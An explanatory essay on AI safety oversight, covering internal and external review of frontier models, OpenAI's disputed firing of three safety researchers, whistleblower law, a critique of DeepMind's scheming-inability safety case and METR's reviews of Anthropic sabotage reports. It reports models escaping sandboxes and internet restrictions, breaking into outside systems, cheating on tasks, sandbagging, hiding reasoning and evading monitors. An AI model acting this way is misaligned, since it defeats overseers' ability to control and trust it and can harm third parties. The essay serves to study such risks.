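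This is only one decision, though, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In July its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Three days before the Journal's story, the company disclosed that an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) had got around its internet restrictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just backed calls for slower development. Releasing a model more deceptive than the last one would have been very hard to defend that week, and the same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

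The decision was also about public release. Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models that go to users, which leaves open how its own staff may still use GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What insiders can see and what they can publish

The best argument for internal teams is that insiders know where the weak points are, or can find out. Bowman and his colleagues spent months asking hundreds of people at Anthropic who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. They found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes to sabotage. Nobody had written a document about the problem, so an outside reviewer could not have asked for one.

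The employees writing the company's own risk report found the problem through their access to colleagues and systems, without needing a separate adversarial team. But they were also free to decide how much weight the problem deserved in their argument, so it is useful to have a second group of employees with the same access to check that judgment.

Insiders with access can still fail to notice problems. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about whether training had affected the honesty of the model's written reasoning, and this came to light only when METR asked questions. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the company had also run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Many employees must have been able to check those filters. Insiders often assume that a colleague has dealt with something that an outsider would have to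 ask about.

Insiders can act quickly. When OpenAI's agent got around its internet restrictions, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its staff can use a new model widely as an agent. Outside evaluators are not routinely involved that early. A day is still very little time, since outside evaluators struggle to design new tests in three weeks. Employees already know the company's systems, but they would mostly have to rely on tests they had prepared beforehand.

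A careful internal argument takes much longer. The pilot sabotage report took about six months, and Bowman hoped later ones would be faster.

Freedom to publish is the weakest of the four conditions for an internal team. The Alignment Stress-Testing team may comment on what Anthropic redacts, but there is no public sign that it could overrule a redaction or publish a review against the company's wishes. Showing the internal review to an outsider partly remedies this. Anthropic did so in both years, and METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the review of the pilot report. If the internal team had concluded that the risk was high, METR would have known. This works only while the company keeps sharing drafts, and the outsider may still be unable to tell the public what they contain.

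Internal reviewers also depend more on the company than the auditors in Gujarat did on the factories. An auditor who lost one factory as a client could still work for the others, but a reviewer at an AI developer has one employer, which decides on promotions and can dismiss people who argue against a release. AI companies commonly pay researchers partly in equity, so reviewers could also lose money if their findings delay an important model.

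Hubinger's team also has incentives to report flaws. It built its reputation by showing how safety measures fail, and a researcher who exposed a serious flaw in a new model would gain standing in the field. There is no public evidence that the team has softened a review to protect the value of anyone's shares.

A shared outlook may be harder to guard against than financial interest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concludes that the company's continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do other beneficial things. People who reject that reasoning have a good reason not to work at Anthropic, so those who do work there are much less likely to argue that the company should never have trained Opus 4.6, even if they argue fiercely about whether it can hide its reasoning.

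## What arguing against release can cost an employee

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Shortly before, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was free to say so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces this post and one in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak say they were fired because of their contact with outside evaluators.

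### From a leaked design to three dismissals

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. It explains that current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

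By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. He and Korbak wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

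On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically.

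A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

### The disputed reasons

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him on his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

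Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*,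 cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Both accounts could be partly true. "The way I communicated with METR" might mean that OpenAI punished Korbak for helping an auditor, or that he broke a rule about which app to use. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the policy and the messages, some of which may no longer exist. Wang's case doesn't fully fit either account. The reason she reports has nothing to do with evaluators, but OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself, so there is no specific public reason for firing her.

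Later reporting has not settled the matter. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers were still asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a firing offence.

The same letter describes two other OpenAI employees who, months before the Hugging Face break-in, warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter does not say that OpenAI punished either employee.

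None of the three researchers is known to have lost their job for opposing a particular release, but an earlier case comes closer. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT (CNN, 2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). Here too, the public knows when the dismissal happened but has two incompatible explanations for it.

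### What evaluators stop hearing

Even when a contract obliges a company to open its files and make staff available for interview, it cannot make an employee mention something the evaluator did not think to ask about, such as the undocumented file-permission problem at Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents relies on interviews, transcripts and a study of the training conditions.

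Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor was switched off for a week. Before telling an evaluator, she has to guess whether the company would count this as sensitive information. If the rules are vague and the penalty is dismissal, it is safest for her to answer only what the evaluator asks. The evaluator then gets true answers but writes an incomplete report, and can't warn readers about the omission because, unlike a redaction, it isn't visible. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

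According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. Korbak has said much the same. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with their former employer, and there is no survey of OpenAI's staff to check them against. Current employees have said little in public, which could be because they are afraid or because they think the company is right.

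In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's main recommendations, and in November it reached agreements with outside assessors. Such agreements settle what the company will provide, but employees also need to know what they may offer on their own initiative.

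Anthropic has partly done this by telling its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories. One excluded category is model architectures, the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak. If a safety case relies on reading a model's reasoning, its critics need to know how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. They can test for this from outside, but the engineers who designed the model are likely to know more. A clear rule would protect an employee who followed it, but it could still keep this evidence from the evaluator.

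### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI has serious reasons to protect confidential information. A model's internal design may decide who wins a very expensive commercial race, and the company cannot get it back once a rival has it. The dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). A security team that had just dealt with that allegation would probably react harshly to a suspected leak, whatever the motive.

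Secrecy can also serve safety. If a design makes models stronger and their reasoning harder to read, publishing the details could help other companies copy it. When Pachocki disputed The Information's story, he also said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Official channels such as Slack help both sides, because the company can check what an employee wrote and the record can clear someone it wrongly suspects. Disappearing messages remove that evidence. Korbak replies that they are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley, which may well be true of private conversations. This defence is weaker for messages about a sensitive investigation if the company's rules on the subject were clear, which the two sides dispute.

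The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Confidentiality explains why the company might not publish its reasons, but not why it would withhold them from the researchers, who already knew any secrets the explanation would contain. If OpenAI had given them a specific reason, their colleagues could also have learned, at least by word of mouth, which conduct to avoid.

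### Shares, exit agreements and the next job

Equity gives employees a plausible reason not to argue for delaying a release, but documented cases of it changing someone's judgement are hard to find. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements provides firmer evidence that equity has been used to discourage criticism.

Those agreements asked departing employees not to disparage the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could later criticise OpenAI. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Staff who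 leave now should face less financial pressure to keep quiet, but they must still protect confidential information.

A company can also make dissent harder without reducing anyone's pay. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other groups. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. Two months after Kokotajlo's comments, Miles Brundage, who led a policy team, left after more than six years, saying that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024).

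Some people who leave AI companies go on to examine their old employers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. She told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. Greenblatt moved from Redwood to METR after working on the Hugging Face investigation. Others leave outside organisations to join AI companies. Korbak was at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research when they led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, and both then joined OpenAI.

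Staff movement between developers and evaluators gives evaluators people who know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, but it also means that an evaluator may be writing about a future employer. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so a researcher who wants to stay in the field has few places to go besides the developers. Being fired for mishandling sensitive information is especially damaging in this field, because embedded evaluators need a reputation for keeping secrets. OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

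### What the law protects

An employee who takes a safety concern to a private evaluator probably has no whistleblower protection in California. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote after the October dismissals that the law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one, Nolan reports. He did not judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

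The whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's AI safety law, took effect in January 2026. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a developer's staff. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

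Korbak's legal position would therefore depend heavily on why OpenAI fired him, which is in dispute. If OpenAI fired him for warning colleagues and managers that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, he might have a claim, provided the danger he described was specific and serious enough. If it fired him over messages to METR or Greenblatt, SB 53 would probably not help him, even if everything he told them was true and important.

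The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers, including contractors and former staff, who report internally or to a public authority. It protects those who go public only in narrower circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. A private evaluator is not a public authority, but the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could in principle appoint an evaluator, and reports made through that channel could then qualify for protection.

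Two bills in the US Congress are relevant to the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would protect reports to federal officials, Congress and supervisors. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. Under the model behind the bill, these organisations would hold government licences. Licensed verifiers would be a natural addition to the people an employee can safely tell. Casar and his colleagues asked Sam Altman for something quicker, a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could immediately extend such a promise to conversations with evaluators, but unless it put the promise into a contract, employees would have to trust the company to keep it.

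## An outside review of DeepMind's safety case from public documents

A developer cannot fire its outside critics, but most of them have to work from whatever it publishes. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used public documents to review Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They concluded that DeepMind had not justified its claim and wrote three counter-cases to explain why.

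### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, along with the tests behind it. They made an inability argument, which spared them the harder job of proving that the model had no bad goals. As the reviewers set it out, the argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
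- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these two abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind also has some room for error, because it only needs to show that one of the abilities is missing.

DeepMind cited expert consensus to support its claim that a model needs situational awareness. It supported its claim about stealth by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people.

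The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short comes from tests of a preview version, published in the model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The preview version never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness challenges in 50 trials. Its best result was 42%, on a task that required changing a configuration to give itself more tools. It did better on stealth, where the report describes its performance as moderate, with low success rates on three of the five challenges.

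### Six people, one day a week

The review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project began, and could comment on a draft near the end. Following Leveson's advice, the team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

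The work went in this order:

1. The team read up on safety cases and on Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking them.
2. Each member read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. The team examined what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support. Two members then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument before criticising the other's work.
4. They drew a model of the whole system that staff would use. It had eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.
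5. They brainstormed ways in which a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail.
6. Some members weighed the test results while others looked for counter-examples and read the works DeepMind had cited.
7. They brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately to prevent groupthink. Together, their first notes already contained many of the problems that the team later documented, and they could already see that the case was incomplete. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. They spent part of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind could have given them, such as the description of the system.

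Two members weighed the test results by asking whether each was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the claim that matters, that the model would lack them in actual use. They valued the thinking the exercise required but said its outputs were not directly useful.

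### Whether the tests establish inability

Barrett and colleagues argue in their first counter-case that DeepMind's tests cannot show that a model lacks stealth or situational awareness. They give six reasons, any one of which would be enough if it were strong.

One reason is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which DeepMind acknowledged was possible but did nothing to rule out. A model with some situational awareness would have the means and a motive to fail a test of situational awareness. The reviewers have no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, but they argue that DeepMind has to assume the model is not capable enough to cheat before it can use the test results to show a lack of capability.

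The range of tests is also narrow. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model with situational awareness might still fail them because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. Most of the tests also run in a single session, whereas a model in daily use could learn about its surroundings over many sessions. These are the most useful findings in the counter-case because anyone can check them against DeepMind's descriptions and DeepMind could fix the problems.

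The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model must cover its tracks, and in the other, it must phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it. They thought two others were weak evidence against the claim. The comparison with humans was also shaky, because DeepMind had tested few people and itself advised taking their scores "with a pinch of salt".

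Two more reasons concern the method. The tests record only what a model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware but chooses not to act. DeepMind also relied almost entirely on this one kind of evidence without arguing that it was enough.

Engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. The reviewers' remaining reason is that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. They may well be right, but this would defeat any safety case that relied on behavioural tests alone, however good the tests were, so it reveals little about Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular.

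### Whether human oversight is enough

In their counter-case on oversight, the reviewers dispute DeepMind's comparison between models and employees. DeepMind needs this comparison because the amount of stealth a model requires depends on how closely people watch it. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting this. DeepMind's paper does not specify who checks the model's work, how fast they can step in or how they would switch the model off.

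The reviewers also doubt that a model is enough like an employee. It works faster and can produce more than anyone can read, and every copy may share the same flaw. A company has a commercial incentive to relax its checks, and the people doing them get tired or come to trust the model. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. DeepMind had already listed several of these problems as possible defeaters, but the reviewers object that it drew its conclusion without resolving them.

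The review's best-known counter-examples are two software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. In both cases, someone had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks did not stop the faulty change.

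Whether these cases count depends on what "severe harm" means. DeepMind's paper does not define it, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike case meets that threshold, so it refutes the unqualified claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The Knight Capital case does not, because the loss was less than half the threshold. DeepMind could argue that even the CrowdStrike case was not severe enough, since another of its papers describes severe harm as significant harm to humanity and leaves the exact threshold to society.

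Both failures were also accidents, so the engineers had nothing to hide, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that does harm on purpose. A misaligned model would need to know which change would do the damage and then get it past a reviewer. That takes some awareness and concealment, though possibly far less than the most skilled humans are capable of, since a deliberate fault can look exactly like an honest mistake. Companies also ship huge numbers of harmless updates. The CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can be enough to cause serious damage, but it doesn't show how easily a model could produce one deliberately.

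If the reviewers are right that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, DeepMind could drop that condition and still argue that a model needs situational awareness, which Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks. But the case would then depend entirely on the eleven situational awareness tests, nine of which measure much the same thing. The reviewers also point out that a model needs less awareness of its own if its operators tell it about its situation, for example by putting internal documents in its instructions.

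Some of the routes to harm that the team worked out require neither ability. In one, a researcher testing a model in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) mistakenly gives it a powerful account and open internet access. Something similar has since happened. Gemini got out of a sandbox run by the testing firm Irregular and entered the systems of three real companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Google said the model treated the websites as part of the test and stopped in all three instances. The article describes nothing close to severe harm, but the ordinary controls failed without any scheming by the model.

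Two of the reviewers took the point about oversight further that August. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robotics company that wanted to reuse DeepMind's safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The company could not, partly because DeepMind had assumed oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. They argue that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, which depends on the developer's restrictions and monitoring to prevent harm. They also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models.

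### Whether testing the product can replace checking the company

The last counter-case would apply even if DeepMind's tests were excellent. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, regulators and engineers do not accept product tests alone. They also want assurance about how the organisation works. Barrett and colleagues describe four ways in which a safety case without such assurance can fail:

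- The developer updates the model, and the test results no longer apply to the version in use.
- The test software has a fault, or a model working inside the company has tampered with it.
- Nobody has the authority to stop a release when commercial pressure builds.
- The people running the tests lack the right training, or work in a culture where they do not report mistakes.

The Nimrod disaster supports this counter-case well, because careless work by the organisations involved undermined the aircraft's safety case. The counter-case is harder to assess as a criticism of DeepMind. The reviewers can show that DeepMind's safety case doesn't describe good version control or people with the power to stop a release, but the company may have both and not have mentioned them in a research paper.

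Readers cannot check all of the reviewers' reasoning either. The team drew detailed diagrams for two of the three counter-cases but left them out to keep the paper short.

### What the team could not find out

The reviewers found many of the problems through careful reading alone. DeepMind did not precisely define "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". The main claim in its diagram was that a misaligned model "could not" cause severe harm, which is stronger than the "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract. The claim also covered all severe harm, while the text was mostly about harm through scheming. One of the two works DeepMind cited for the expert consensus on situational awareness also describes failures that can occur without such awareness.

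Other questions could not be answered from public documents:

| Question | What DeepMind had published | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the system? | Tests mostly of the model on its own | Memory, tools and stored information could make up for abilities the model lacks |
| Who would use it? | A reference to "internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products used by billions |
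| Did anyone analyse the hazards systematically? | Informal descriptions of sabotage to code, research and decisions | Without likelihoods or risk targets, nobody can say how strong the evidence needs to be |
| Did the case inform a decision? | A citation in the model card, and a safety framework that treats this risk as exploratory | A research paper does not need to meet the standard of a release decision |

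The last question affects how harsh the verdict should be. The reviewers said they judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the September 2025 version they consulted, calls its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. That makes it less likely that the safety case was used to decide anything, although DeepMind published this version months after the case. If the paper was only a trial of a method, many of the gaps are work that DeepMind had not yet done.

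DeepMind may since have given these abilities a more formal role. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, ten days before the review, lists a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

Outsiders could have checked a little more without DeepMind's help, because DeepMind had released the model and the tests. Another team could have rerun the tests, perhaps giving the model memory and extra tools. The reviewers do not report doing this. A rerun might have shown that the model was more capable than DeepMind had found, but detecting sandbagging would probably have required deeper access to the model.

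### Inadequate but not shown to be unsafe

The reviewers say their counter-cases are meant to show only that DeepMind stated its claim more strongly than it had justified, not that severe harm will occur. This is the weaker of the two conclusions an unsafety argument can reach, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been as harmless as DeepMind thought. The reviewers also say the gaps reflect the current state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

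Evidence of actual misbehaviour would be more relevant to the stronger conclusion. DeepMind's case covered what the model could do but not what it tended to do. The team noted this doubt at the start but did not develop it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later paper, reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% under a more aggressive automated tester. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. Misbehaviour in simulations falls far short of showing that a model would cause a billion dollars of damage.

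DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review, and the review does not say whether the company commented on the draft. DeepMind's later documents address some of the same topics. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on AI control, on independent external testing, and on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its weapons tests. There is no sign that the review prompted these sections, and other developers were dealing with the same problems. The sandbagging objection has probably become harder to answer because, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, evaluation awareness is much higher in the new model.

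Barrett and colleagues worried that publishing their criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. The worry is reasonable, because they could write such a detailed critique only because DeepMind had been unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses. A vaguer company would have given them less to criticize. They tried to reduce this risk by keeping their criticism constructive and based on evidence, and they praised DeepMind for publishing. They also recommended that a safety case supporting a decision to deploy list the company as its author instead of individual employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

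## METR's outside reviews and its own risk report

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had to leave basic questions unanswered, such as who would use the model and what tools it would have. METR has been able to ask developers such questions and read some of their internal documents. In return, it has usually let developers control part of what it publishes.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as the evaluation arm of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it model access and free usage.

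Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argued that some risk from its models was very low. In May it also published its own risk report, covering four companies.

### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 on 20 August 2025, about ten weeks before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also gave METR the unredacted text, sample data from its alignment tests and the draft internal review.

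METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. Two examples were that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that METR knew about any unusual innovation that would make the model more capable. Anthropic answered the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a very weak check, but the method is good because a company that slanted its answers could not count on its employees to slant theirs in the same way.

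METR's written questions had more effect. They exposed the misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and the company revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It mainly disputed how much Anthropic could infer from the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted the claim, but thought that some misaligned reasoning could be "instinctual", so simple that the model would not need to write it down. Recognising a test might be that simple, in which case Anthropic's alignment tests might have measured how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested. METR considered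 this unlikely to create a significant risk in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

METR also could not see how Anthropic had decided that certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a future model, were too complex for Opus 4. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were none.

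An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then, which is the purpose of a review. But the public saw only the improved argument, so it could not tell how weak the original had been or what the company would have published without a reviewer.

Anthropic redacted its estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR saw the estimate and thought the redaction was appropriate, but it could not directly verify the figure.

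### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026 METR began publishing two versions of each review. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, and METR sent back a review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

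METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version and lists what changed. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour, as the source of dangerous goals. METR had pointed out that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training.

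For this review, METR read the five passages Anthropic had redacted, saw a draft of the internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as artificial, and had not studied in depth how that recognition affected the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. In its own measurements of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The two sets of runs used different software and different ways of detecting cheating, so the comparison is rough. The cheating does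 show that training had not made the model reliably honest, although cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting a catastrophe.

The other disagreement was about what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to work alone was a small staff survey. METR wanted testable predictions about which long tasks the model would fail, and a stronger attempt to find out how well the model could hide its reasoning. METR marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

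METR accepted the overall conclusion despite this uncertainty, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. This track record is reasonable evidence, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model. Relying on it is also a milder version of the "safe anyway" reasoning behind the Nimrod safety case. Unlike the people who signed off on the aircraft, METR had read the report carefully and told readers how much it was relying on the track record.

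Private correspondence with Anthropic changed METR's view in ways that public documents could not have. Opus 4.6 had done much better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful task without being noticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

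METR's recommendations also show how incomplete the safeguards were. METR suggested that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%.

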